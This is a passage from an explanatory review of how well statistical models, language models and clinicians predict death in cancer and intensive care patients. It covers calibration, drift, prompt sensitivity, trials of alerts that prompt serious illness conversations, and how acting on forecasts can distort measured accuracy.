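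So the index does not always miss most deaths, but in this test it was weak at ranking patients by risk. Its AUROC was 0.73, well below the 0.86 the company had reported for cancer patients. The company had built the index for adults in general, about 1.5% of whom died within a year, and had left out cancer stage because hospitals do not reliably record it in a form the software can use.

Stanford's own cancer model had an AUROC of 0.82 on the same outpatients, though it had the advantage of being trained on data from the hospitals where Gensheimer tested it. Gensheimer set its cut-off to also flag 484 patients, and reports a positive predictive value of 65%. This must be a mistake, because 65% of 484 is 315, more than the number of patients who died. The model's published sensitivity of 75% implies about 223 correct predictions, or 46% of those flagged, which is still better than the Epic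 index's 38%.

Few models are tested this way, and even fewer studies also ask doctors about the same patients. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 studies and found that 66% had tested a model only on data from the same place as the training data. Another 17% had tested one on data from elsewhere, and 17% had tried one in clinical practice. In an earlier review of 15 cancer models, *Machine Learning–Based Short-Term Mortality Prediction Models for Patients With Cancer*, Lu, Xu and colleagues found AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.92, but judged 12 of the studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias.

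### When medicine changes and the formula does not

A model's forecasts are based on how past patients fared, so they can become less accurate as treatments or patients change. Researchers call this drift. Surgeons developed the Tokuhashi score before modern targeted drugs and immunotherapy came into wide use. In Nottingham, the score predicted that eight patients would live for more than a year, while the oncologists, who knew about the new drugs, predicted 40. The actual number was 31.

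Drift can also be quick and temporary. At City of Hope, the model's AUROC across all the hospital's patients fell in late spring 2020, when the pandemic led the hospital to postpone visits or hold them remotely. The AUROC recovered that summer. Zachariah and colleagues saw no clear trend among the patients in the comparison with clinicians.

A model may keep ranking patients well while its percentages become too high or too low. Stone and colleagues found an example in the Feliu nomogram, a chart that estimates a patient's chance of survival from the course of the illness and four blood and clinical measurements.

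 Its C-index was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 in the study that introduced it, but its forecasts were too low.

| Days | Patients who survived | Nomogram's median forecast | Clinicians' median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80.7% | 72.0% | 80% |
| 30 | 65.1% | 50.3% | 70% |
| 60 | 47.1% | 28.9% | 50% |

The nomogram gave three quarters of the patients at most a 45% chance of surviving 60 days, yet 47% of all the patients survived that long. Stone and colleagues call it well calibrated because its calibration slope was close to 1, but forecasts with the right slope can still all be too low. The low forecasts could be due to improvements in treatment since the nomogram was developed, or to differences between these patients and those it was developed on.

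### Correcting a model and correcting a doctor

Researchers can often repair this kind of error without building a new model. They take recent patients with known outcomes and adjust the old forecasts to fit. The usual method works with log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds.

Changing a moves every forecast up or down, and changing b spreads them out or draws them together. In PiPS2, for example, the PiPS-B forecasts of survival to 14 days were too high by about 0.2 on this scale. Setting a to −0.202 and leaving b at 1 would change a forecast of 90% to 88%, and one of 65% to 60%.

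As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. Recalibration could fix the Feliu nomogram's low forecasts, but it could not make the Epic index better at identifying which cancer patients will die.

An overall correction can also leave errors in particular groups. The Epic index labelled as high-risk 27% of the patients whose deaths would not have surprised the Stanford oncologists, but only two of the 22 among them who were Hispanic or Latino with their race recorded as "Other". Zaidi and colleagues found that 105 of the 121 studies had not looked for such differences.

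Doctors' forecasts can be recalibrated in the same way if they are percentages. Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering could have lowered all the clinicians' estimates by a suitable amount. But one correction for everybody would not suit clinicians with different biases, and most make too few forecasts for an individual correction. The City of Hope clinicians answered an average of 42 questions each in 20 months, which would include only about six deaths. They also answered yes or no, so there were no percentages to adjust.

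A doctor who learns of a bias may start to adjust for it, and the old correction would then push the forecasts too far the other way. A model's formula stays the same until someone alters it, so researchers can run it on thousands of past patients and measure its errors precisely. But a one-year forecast takes a year to check, plus any delay in reporting deaths, so even a newly recalibrated model reflects the care patients received more than a year earlier.

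## Do language models share the doctors' optimism?

Language models mostly don't share the doctors' optimism. The general-purpose models that researchers tested in 2026 tended to predict too many deaths or too little survival, whereas the hospice doctors expected patients to live longer than they did. But the models' errors changed with the prompt, the text a user gives a model, including the instructions and the patient's details. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* that one prompt led a model to predict death for four times as many cancer patients as died, while another led the same model to miss nearly half of the deaths.

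### Where a language model's risk comes from

The City of Hope model learned from patients with known outcomes, whereas a general language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. That text includes medical writing, so the model can often recognise a dangerous illness, but nobody has used deaths among the patients being assessed to set its cut-off or correct its risk estimates.

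Researchers can ask a language model for a percentage, or they can ask for one of two words and look up the probability the model assigned to each. Zhan and colleagues used the words POSITIVE for survival beyond 90 days and NEGATIVE for death, and calculated

score = P(NEGATIVE) / [P(NEGATIVE) + P(POSITIVE)].

A score of 0.9 means the model strongly favoured one word over the other, not that 90% of patients with that score die. A cut-off of 0.5 is therefore only a default.

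### Too many deaths and too little time

In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for patients with acute kidney failure. They left out most of the survivors, so about half of the 1,354 patients in the sample had died in hospital. GPT-4o predicted death for 93% of the patients who died, but also for 87% of those who survived. In the full group of 4,714 admissions, only 19% died. At the same rates, GPT-4o would have predicted death for 88% of that group, and about four in five of those predictions would have been wrong.

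The prompt's wording probably explains some of this. The model had to answer "yes" if the note suggested that the patient was "at risk" of dying in hospital. Like "I would not be surprised", "at risk" can be true of a patient who will probably live. The notes may also have misled the model. Survivors whom GPT-4o wrongly flagged had notes about twice as long as those it classified correctly, and the long notes often described severe illness and intensive treatment in detail but improvement only briefly.

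Asking for a number did not remove the pessimism. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in Taiwan used the ChatGPT website in March 2026, when it offered GPT-5.3 Instant, to estimate the risk of death for 435 intensive care patients with a brain haemorrhage. They entered 18 facts about each patient. Of the 435, 86 died in hospital. With the simplest prompt, the model gave about 237 patients a risk of at least 50%, and 83 of them (35%) died. Anyone who read those risks as percentages would have expected at least half of the group to die. However, the prompt asked for a "relative" likelihood of death, which is ambiguous. Kuo and colleagues also did not formally test calibration, and they caution against reading their results as direct evidence of miscalibration.

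Neither study asked doctors about the same patients. Intensive care staff in other studies were also too pessimistic, so in this setting the models may have erred in the same direction as doctors.

The evidence on survival time comes from cancer patients with much longer to live than those in hospice. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) used the records of about 23,000 patients with one of five cancers, drawn from two American datasets, MSK-CHORD and Providence. The researchers turned each patient's records into a short written description and asked GPT-5.6-Sol for the patient's chance of being alive at six-month intervals over the next ten years.

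The average predicted survival curves were close to the actual ones for about three years in MSK-CHORD and five in Providence, then tended to fall too low. The forecasts stopped at ten years, so any single survival time calculated from them would be too short for patients who lived much longer, but this limit does not explain why the curves were too low before year ten. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that much of the text a model learns from describes patients who had older treatments.

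For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, GPT-5.6-Sol's survival estimates were off by 2.35 years on average, compared with 2.16 years for a model trained on that dataset. GPT-5.6-Sol also ranked patients less accurately than the trained models did in all ten combinations of cancer and dataset. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, its average error in years was smaller than the trained model's, but its C-index, a measure of ranking accuracy, was lower (0.75 versus 0.82).

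In the brain haemorrhage study, language models also ranked patients less well than a trained model. Their best AUROC was 0.874, compared with 0.913 for the trained model. The same was true in a study of severe pneumonia, *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026), where the AUROC for death within 28 days was 0.78 for ChatGPT and 0.90 for a trained model.

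### How the prompt changes the forecast

Zhan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the error depends on the prompt. They tested Qwen3-8B, a fairly small, freely downloadable model, on 5,666 records of cancer patients leaving a Boston hospital. They gave the model the summary doctors wrote at discharge and asked it to predict whether the patient would die within 90 days.

The researchers tried two versions of the question. The short one asked for a positive or negative "survival outlook" without defining those words, while the longer one defined "negative" as unlikely to survive beyond 90 days. They also tried adding the summaries and outcomes of five past patients, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the new patient.

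The table shows approximate results per 1,000 patients at a cut-off of 0.5, calculated from published averages that give each of the 11 cancers equal weight.

| Prompt | Predicted to die | Deaths foreseen (of 164) | False alarms (of 836) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief question | 688 | 160 | 528 | 0.828 |
| Fuller question | 357 | 136 | 221 | 0.858 |
| Fuller question, five random patients | 184 | 88 | 96 | 0.809 |
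| Fuller question, five similar patients | 181 | 87 | 94 | 0.818 |

The brief question may have produced so many predictions of death because a "negative outlook" could describe almost anyone with advanced cancer. Defining the words nearly halved the number of patients predicted to die, and adding examples halved it again.

With examples, the model predicted roughly the right number of deaths, but it ranked patients less well than without them. The share of correct answers rose from 75% to 83%, mainly because there were fewer false alarms, but this was still slightly lower than if it had predicted survival for everybody.

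The model's answer moved towards death when more of the five past patients used as examples had died, even if the researchers had picked them at random, without regard to the new patient. Most past patients had survived, so the examples usually pushed the answer towards survival.

The similar patients did provide some useful information, since a forecast based only on how many of the five had died had an AUROC of 0.72. But the new patient's own summary was much more informative, and the examples reduced its influence on the answer. Prompt length may also have mattered, since the five examples increased it from about 2,700 tokens (words or parts of words) to 16,000.

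The larger Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern. It predicted death for 34% of patients without examples, 21% with random examples and 16% with similar ones, while its AUROC fell from 0.871 to 0.855 and 0.848, respectively. Examples of similar patients may help in other settings. Zhan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such examples improved a Llama-3 model's ranking of patients with brain tumours, raising its AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813. That study did not test random examples, so the improvement may not have come from the patients' similarity.

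Kuo and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 Instant examples of patients who had all died. They also tried asking it for step-by-step reasoning. The results below use a 50% cut-off, and the share predicted to die is calculated from the published percentages.

| Prompt | Predicted to die | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's details only | 54% | 96.5% | 56.0% | 0.874 |
| Examples of deaths | 69% | 98.8% | 38.0% | 0.861 |
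| Step-by-step reasoning | 46% | 89.5% | 64.9% | 0.868 |
| Both | 44% | 89.5% | 67.1% | 0.864 |

About 20% of the patients died, so every prompt produced far too many predictions of death. Including examples of deaths in the prompt increased the number further, as Zhan and colleagues' results would suggest, unless the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Kuo and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of the differences may be random.

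Repeating the same prompt can give fairly stable forecasts. When Zambrano Chaves and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol three times on the MSK-CHORD patients, a patient's predicted survival typically varied by about 0.23 years. They tested this stability with only one model and one prompt, and none of these results show how newer models would behave.

### Can calibration correct the error?

A better cut-off can reduce the number of false alarms. Zhan and colleagues took the scores Qwen3-8B gave without examples and used separate patients with known outcomes to find the cut-off for each cancer that produced the most correct answers. The best cut-offs were 0.998 or higher. With them, the model was right 86.5% of the time, more often than with examples, but it predicted death for only 9% of patients and correctly predicted about 36% of deaths. It now predicted too few deaths instead of too many, because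 the researchers had counted a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad.

In the brain haemorrhage study, the cut-offs that best balanced sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, depending on the prompt. At those cut-offs, both measures were about 75% for every prompt. Kuo and colleagues chose and tested the cut-offs on the same patients, so the cut-offs might work less well on new patients.

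Changing the cut-off does not turn a score into an accurate probability. Qwen3-8B had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.227 without examples and 0.144 when it was shown similar patients as examples. Giving every patient the same 16.4% risk would have scored 0.137, better than both, despite not ranking patients at all. Qwen3-32B did slightly better than this benchmark with similar patients (0.123) but worse without examples (0.181).

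Researchers could recalibrate a language model's risk estimates by adjusting the log odds, as they do for trained models. Zhan and colleagues fitted only cut-offs, so their study does not show how well this would work. The correction would also have to be specific to the prompt, because one that lowered the estimates from the brief question to match the actual death rate would make those from a prompt with examples far too low.

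Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues tried a different method, conformal prediction, which can give more than one possible answer for a patient. They ran the prompt 30 times for each patient and recorded the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to "yes" and "no". They used half the patients to set a threshold low enough that the true answer's probability would reach it about 90% of the time. For each of the other patients, they kept every answer whose probability reached the threshold, whether that was death, survival or both.

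The answers the method kept included the true outcome for 90.4% of these patients, as intended. The rate was 99.7% among those who died but only 81.1% among those who survived. For two thirds of patients the method kept both answers, which doesn't help a doctor. The published percentages imply that when it kept only one, that answer was almost always death, and 29% of those patients survived. In the full group, where far fewer patients died, about 63% of such patients would have survived.

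Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues suggest setting separate thresholds for deaths and survivors. This could make the method equally reliable for both groups, but it would not help GPT-4o recognise survivors, so the method might still give both answers for many patients.

GPT-5.6-Sol's survival curves also failed a calibration test in all ten patient groups (five cancers in each of two datasets). The trained models failed in four. The test checks whether deaths are spread along the predicted curves as expected. For example, a tenth of patients should die while their predicted chance of being alive is still above 90%. With thousands of patients, the test can detect small errors, so failing it does not show that the errors were large. The paper's discussion describes GPT-5.6-Sol as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence, but the paper's table shows that it clearly failed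 the test for both.

### A comparison with intensive care clinicians

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, compared three intensive care clinicians with Decision2Care, an AI system. Its model, Jev 1.13.0, assigns probabilities to a list of options and does not write text. Decision2Care chooses which records to read, one at a time, then estimates the patient's chances of dying within 30 and 90 days. It made its forecasts eight hours after patients arrived at an emergency department.

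The clinicians, two specialists and a trainee, made forecasts for 72 of the same patients. They could read every record available to the system, while the system had read about half of them. The comparison put the system at a disadvantage, because the researchers deliberately chose many cases that it had got wrong but did not select cases by whether the clinicians would get them wrong. The system's 90-day prediction was wrong in 33 of the 72 cases (46%), compared with 26% of the full set they were drawn from.

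Even so, the system's AUROC did not clearly differ from that of the clinicians' average forecast at either date. Bao and colleagues then weighted the cases to reflect the original mix.

| Deaths within | Decision2Care's AUROC | Range for the three clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.90 | 0.88–0.93 |
| 90 days | 0.84 | 0.82–0.89 |

The weighted results depend so heavily on a few cases that they are about as precise as results from 15 equally weighted patients, so the system could be somewhat better or worse than the clinicians. The evidence that it can rank patients by risk is firmer. Its AUROC for 30-day deaths was 0.871 across 8,565 cases from the Boston hospital and 0.813 among 555 patients with blood clots in the lungs at Stanford.

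AUROC doesn't measure whether the system or the clinicians predicted too many deaths or too few. Bao and colleagues say that hospitals would still need to set and test cut-offs for the system's mortality forecasts on their own patients. The system and the clinicians were often wrong about the same people. In 20 of the 33 cases where the system's 90-day prediction was wrong, at least two of the three clinicians were wrong as well.

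## Does showing doctors an algorithm's forecast change what they do?

A model's forecast helps a patient only if the doctor believes it and acts differently because of it, and the change is good for the patient. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately. Doctors readily adopt a model's figure when they see it, and alerts lead them to record more conversations about patients' wishes. There is much less evidence that patients enter hospice earlier or spend less of their last month in hospital.

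### Do doctors forecast better after seeing a model's figure?

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, surveyed 51 American oncologists who treated lung cancer, 27 of whom were professional contacts of the lead researcher. The oncologists read about three invented patients with advanced lung cancer and estimated how many months each would live. They also said whether they would refer each patient to palliative care and whether they would discuss advance care planning (deciding what treatment the patient would want later).

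The oncologists then read each case again with one extra sentence from an imaginary "predictive algorithm". One version gave a range, such as 18 to 24 months. Another only compared the patient with the rest of the oncologist's patients, for example by calling the prognosis poor. A third did both. The researchers matched the versions to the patients at random.

| What the oncologists had read | Estimates counted as accurate |
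|---|---|
| Case description only | 54.9% |
| Description and comparison with other patients | 56.8% |
| Description and range in months | 82.3% |
| Description, range and comparison | 88.2% |

Accuracy rose to 75.8% across all three versions. The comparison alone made no clear difference, so the improvement probably did not come from reading the case twice.

Because the patients were invented, an answer counted as "accurate" if it was within 33% of a figure from a published lung cancer index, which the researchers had adjusted after consulting five specialists. The algorithm's range was centred on the same figure. For a patient with a figure of 21 months, the algorithm gave 18 to 24 months, and any answer from about 14 to 28 months counted as accurate. An oncologist could therefore be counted as accurate by copying any number from the algorithm's range. The study shows that most oncologists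 will move towards a model's figure, but not that this brings their estimates closer to actual survival. It also did not test whether they would notice a bad forecast.

The oncologists' decisions hardly changed. Each of the 51 oncologists answered both questions for three patients, and the published percentages imply that, of the 153 answers to each question, two changed for care planning and one for palliative referral. The index predicted 4.5 months of survival for the sickest patient, but 98% of the oncologists had already recommended care planning and 94% palliative care, so there was little room for change. Only 43% had recommended palliative care for the healthiest patient, but a forecast of 35 months gave them no new reason to refer. Guidelines recommend both steps for all three patients, whatever the forecast. Parikh and colleagues also suggest that the oncologists may have stuck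 to their first answers.

### What if the doctor and the model have to agree?

A hospital could instead combine the two forecasts by a fixed rule, without asking doctors to change their minds. At City of Hope, the model raised about a third as many false alarms as the clinicians and missed the same share of deaths. Zachariah and colleagues found that 68.6% of the patients whom both had predicted would die did so within three months, compared with 34.8% of all those the clinicians had flagged. Requiring both to agree raised specificity to 99.0%, but it cut the share of deaths predicted from 29.7% to 12.5%.

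Requiring agreement always has this effect on sensitivity, because it can only remove patients from the clinicians' list, and some of those patients will die. A rule that flags a patient when either the clinician or the model does can only add to that list, so it catches more deaths and usually raises more false alarms. We estimate from the published percentages that this rule would have caught about 45% of the deaths at City of Hope, with a specificity of about 88%.

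The joint predictions were highly accurate, but the clinicians and the model were not fully independent checks on each other, because their false alarms overlapped. If the false alarms had been independent, they would have coincided for about nine of the 2,628 patients who survived. They coincided for about 27, presumably because some survivors had signs of severe illness that influenced both predictions.

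A stricter cut-off for the model alone might have worked just as well. If the model's scores follow two bell curves, as assumed earlier, a cut-off that caught 12.5% of deaths would have a specificity of about 99.2%. About 73% of the patients it flagged would die, slightly better than the result of requiring agreement.

Hospital doctors' responses to real alerts fit this estimate. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues compared counting only the alerts that doctors agreed with against simply raising the alert's cut-off to 50%. Doctors' agreement caught more deaths but had lower specificity and lower overall accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the doctors' judgement did not meaningfully improve prediction. When doctors agreed with an alert, they were much more likely to act by recording a goals-of-care conversation, referring the patient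 to palliative care or changing the resuscitation plan. However, they may have agreed most readily about patients for whom they already planned to do these things.

Shiraishi and colleagues tested a combined rule on the 357 Kitakyushu cancer patients, 158 of whom died within 21 days. They calculated the Palliative Prognostic Index from the patients' records and counted a score above 6 as a prediction of death within 21 days. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

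| Who predicts death within 21 days | Patients flagged | Deaths foreseen (of 158) | Sensitivity | False alarms (of 199) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 80 | 59 | 37.3% | 21 | 89.4% |
| Index | 148 | 93 | 58.9% | 55 | 72.4% |
| Either | 181 | 114 | 72.2% | 67 | 66.3% |
| Both | 47 | 38 | 24.1% | 9 | 95.5% |

Adding the index nearly doubled the number of deaths foreseen but more than tripled the false alarms. Most of the gain came from flagging more patients. The doctors' forecasts had an AUROC of 0.732. Under the bell-curve assumption, a looser cut-off for those forecasts alone would have caught about two thirds of the deaths at the same specificity of 66.3%. The index seems to have added a little information to the doctors' forecasts.

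Of the 176 patients for whom neither the doctor nor the index predicted death, 44 (25%) died within 21 days. Shiraishi and colleagues therefore warn against using the combined rule to postpone planning. The doctors never saw the scores, so the study does not show how they would have responded.

### Alerts that prompt a conversation

The best evidence on decisions comes from *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (2020), a randomised trial at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. Manz, Parikh and colleagues wanted clinicians to hold more "serious illness conversations", guided discussions of what patients understand about their illness and what matters most to them. All the clinicians had already been trained to hold them.

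Every Thursday, a model estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Clinicians received a list of up to six patients with the highest risks, excluding anyone whose risk was below 10%. On the morning of the appointment, they also received a text message suggesting a conversation, unless they had opted out. A weekly email showed them how many conversations they had held and how they compared with colleagues. The clinics switched from usual care to the alerts in random order, a few at a time. Before a clinic switched, the model scored its patients, but its clinicians did not see the lists.

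In the first results, from 14,607 patients, clinicians recorded a serious illness conversation at 3.6% of high-risk patients' visits before the alerts and 15.2% afterwards. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the full 40 weeks of follow-up, by which time the trial had 20,506 patients.

| Outcome | Usual care | With alerts |
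|---|---|---|
| Conversation recorded, visits by high-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversation recorded, other visits | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Conversation recorded, patients who died | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Entered hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |
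| Average days in hospice | 23.9 | 25.5 |

The alerts clearly led to more recorded conversations, although the raw figures probably exaggerate the effect. The odds of a conversation at a high-risk visit were 4.5 times as high with the alerts, but 2.6 times after adjusting for the clinic and the period. Parikh, who worked on the trial, said in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that a small number of doctors accounted for most of the increase.

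The trial also can't separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the text messages, because no clinic received reminders about patients chosen without a model. The comparison with colleagues probably contributed less, because clinicians had received a version of it for about a year before the trial and also received it during usual care.

The fall in late cancer treatment is less certain. The odds of receiving cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life were 30% lower with the alerts before adjustment and 75% lower after it, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. The raw fall was also mostly among patients the algorithm had not flagged. Their rate fell from 18% (nine of 50) to 8.4% (22 of 261), while the rate for high-risk patients fell from 8.3% (15 of 181) to 7.2% (50 of 696). (The paper prints 70 and 347 instead of 50 and 261, which does not fit its own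 totals.) After adjustment, the effect is larger among high-risk patients instead, but neither result is statistically clear on its own.

Adding to the text reminders achieved little more. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports a second Pennsylvania trial, of 4,450 high-risk patients, in which every group kept the reminders. The trial randomly added comparisons with colleagues for some clinicians, and a short questionnaire to prepare some patients for a conversation. Within six months, clinicians had recorded conversations with 11.2% of patients when there were only reminders, 11.5% with one addition and 14.1% with both. Palliative care referrals stayed at about 8% in every group, and aggressive treatment near death did not clearly change.

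### How many deaths did the alerts miss?

Critics of the Pennsylvania model point to its low sensitivity. Lu and colleagues note in their review of cancer models that it had an AUROC of 0.89 but identified only 27% of the patients who died within 180 days. The 27% figure comes from an earlier test of the model, which used a much higher cut-off than the trial did. According to Physician's Weekly, the test counted patients as high-risk if their predicted risk was at least 40%, and only 2.5% of patients met that cut-off.

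In a Canadian assessment of such alerts, Xie and Butcher repeat the criticism but misread the cut-off as selecting the 40% of patients at highest risk, which is impossible given the model's reported specificity of 99%. Their better point is that the trial's researchers lowered the cut-off to 10% without first checking how well the model worked at that level.

By the end of the trial's follow-up, 1,417 patients had died, and the model had rated 795 of them as high-risk.

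| Cut-off | Patients above it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, earlier test | 2.5% | 27% | 99% | 45% |
| 10%, trial | 11% | 56% | 92% | 35% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the test counted deaths within 180 days and the trial counted deaths by the end of follow-up. Still, the lower cut-off seems to have missed 44% of deaths instead of 73%. The programme could still have reached some of the 622 patients who died without a high-risk rating, since conversations also became more common at other visits. Manz and colleagues suggest that the alerts got clinicians used to thinking about the risk of death.

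A cut-off of 40% makes sense if a missed death is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and one of 10% if it is nine times as bad. The 10% cut-off is easier to defend for prompting a conversation than for stopping treatment. But each extra alert takes up a clinician's time, and Xie and Butcher cite evidence that clinicians pay less attention to alerts as they accumulate.

### Would doctors have chosen the same patients?

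In *Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction*, 20 primary care doctors in Boston judged which of their own patients needed a serious illness conversation, without knowing how a model had rated them. The patients had serious illnesses other than cancer or were in a programme for people with complex needs. The model rated a patient high-risk if any of its eight component models put the patient's chance of dying within a year at 50% or more. The comparison covered 284 patients, after excluding those who had died or whom the doctors did not recognise.

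| | Model: high risk | Model: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor: conversation needed | 123 | 56 |
| Doctor: conversation not needed | 22 | 83 |

The doctors agreed that 85% of the high-risk patients needed a conversation. Of the other 22, they considered 14 stable or fairly robust, and two were already receiving palliative care. They also wanted conversations with 56 (40%) of the patients whom the model rated as low-risk. Those ratings were not necessarily wrong, because the model predicted death, not the need for a conversation.

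Only 20 of the 66 doctors the researchers approached took part, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. The researchers also chose similar numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients, a mix that doctors would not see in an ordinary clinic. *Can Machine Learning Improve Cancer Care?* (Glickman, 2019) describes an earlier Pennsylvania survey in which 15 oncologists thought 100 of 171 flagged patients (58%) were suitable for a conversation.

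The Boston doctors agreed with the model about 123 patients, but considered a conversation highly feasible for only 36 of them. They thought that 17 of the 123 would benefit from a discussion about hospice.

### Why more conversations may not change care

The SUPPORT researchers faced this problem in 1995, when they tried to improve care for seriously ill hospital patients by giving doctors, patients and families more information, including forecasts from a statistical model. In their commentary on *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, Zhong and Lynn call these efforts "utterly ineffectual". They note that where patients died depended strikingly on how many hospital beds were available locally, and conclude that the usual routine of care probably outweighs what patients want. The doctors' forecasts for cancer patients were already accurate on average, so better forecasts may have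 had little to correct.

Newer programmes have changed what doctors record more than what happens to patients. *Machine Learning for Targeted ACP in Cancer Patients* (Ma, 2024) found that alerts from a model were followed by many more recorded conversations about care planning on a cancer ward at Duke University, but hospice referrals, intensive care admissions, length of stay and resuscitation plans did not differ. A later randomised trial, *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning* (Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025), also concluded that such alerts can prompt doctors to record these conversations during a hospital stay.

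Automated alerts can increase referrals when they directly promote palliative care. *Automated EHR Alerts Strengthen Palliative Care Access* describes a pooled analysis of five trials with 26,701 patients, in which alerts made a palliative care consultation 2.67 times as likely. The alerts had a marginal effect on hospice use and no effect on intensive care admissions, length of stay or families' psychological wellbeing.

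Xie and Butcher describe a larger change at an American cancer practice, where hospice referrals rose nearly 13-fold after it introduced a commercial alert system. But the study only compared referrals before and after, so other changes could have contributed. Randomised evidence is scarce. Of the 121 machine-learning studies that Zaidi and colleagues reviewed, only seven were randomised trials or other tests of an intervention.

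A conversation could still be worthwhile even if it changed no treatment. Manz and colleagues cite a trial in which conversations based on the same guide eased patients' anxiety and depression, but did not measure either in their own trial. Shiraishi and colleagues cite a large trial in which structured care planning increased the use of palliative care but did not improve quality of life.

### When a forecast helps to cause the death

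A forecast of death can come true because doctors respond to it by withdrawing treatment. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients on ventilators an 80% risk of death, when only 60 would die if treatment continued. The doctors believe the forecast and withdraw treatment from 50 patients chosen at random, all of whom die. 30 of the other 50 also die. The model looks perfectly calibrated because 80 patients died, but 20 of them would have lived with continued treatment.

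When doctors act on forecasts, they can also make a worthless forecaster look skilled. Suppose 200 patients each have a 50% risk of death with full treatment, and someone labels half of them "high-risk" at random. Doctors then withdraw treatment from 40 of those labeled high-risk.

| Label | Deaths if nobody acts on it | Deaths if doctors withdraw treatment from 40 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk (100 patients) | 50 | 70 |
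| Low-risk (100 patients) | 50 | 50 |

Sensitivity rises from 50% to 58% (70 of 120 deaths), and specificity from 50% to 62.5% (50 of 80 survivors). The AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.60, even though the labels contain no information about the patients.

This problem can distort comparisons between doctors and models. A doctor's forecast influences treatment, while a hidden model's forecast does not. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients they expect to die, their forecasts will look more accurate than they were, and the hidden model may look worse by comparison. The problem can also make a model look more accurate. If doctors usually stopped treating patients with a certain test result, a model trained on their records will learn that the result predicts death. Its forecasts may be correct for patients who receive the same care, but they do not show what would happen if treatment continued.

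The size of the distortion depends on what doctors do with the forecast. Stopping a ventilator can cause death within hours, whereas talking with a patient about their wishes, or even deciding against one last round of chemotherapy, will usually change the date of death much less. The distortion is therefore likely to be larger in studies of intensive care patients than in studies of hospice patients.

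Forecasts can also help doctors prevent the deaths they predict. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a randomised trial, an AI system alerted doctors to patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death. Among patients with high-risk tracings, those whose doctors got the alert received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of those in the control group. The estimate is imprecise because there were few such deaths. Anyone who looked only at the patients with alerts would have seen mostly false alarms and might have concluded that the system predicted death poorly.

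### Needless alarm or late referral?

Most patients whose predicted risk is above a low cut-off will not die soon. In the first Pennsylvania trial, 65% of the high-risk patients were still alive at the end of follow-up, and in the second, 83% were. If clinicians told all of these patients that they were probably dying, they would frighten most of them for no reason. The alerts did not require clinicians to say this, because they can ask what matters to a patient without predicting a death.

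Of the 1,166 patients who answered Takvorian and colleagues' questionnaire, 88% wanted to know "all the details" from their care team, and 62% were willing to go through "everything" for a chance of living longer. Only eight of the 2,267 patients assigned to receive the questionnaire reported concerns. However, almost half did not reply, and they may have been less keen to discuss their illness.

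Patients are often identified late as needing palliative care, which leaves them little time to benefit from it. Xie and Butcher cite Canadian figures showing that half of patients died within 22 days of being identified, and within 11 days if they were identified in hospital. In 1999, Zhong and Lynn questioned whether much earlier warning would help, since weight loss and growing weakness may give most cancer patients enough notice to settle their affairs. At the time, nobody had tested whether patients and families were better off doing so months earlier.

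Zhong and Lynn also report that SUPPORT patients who acknowledged even a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort care to treatment aimed at prolonging life. This supports asking patients what they want even when their predicted risk of death is low, because some would choose differently long before death became likely. Hospice referral needs a higher risk cut-off, because a patient with a 10% risk will probably outlive the six-month limit for hospice.
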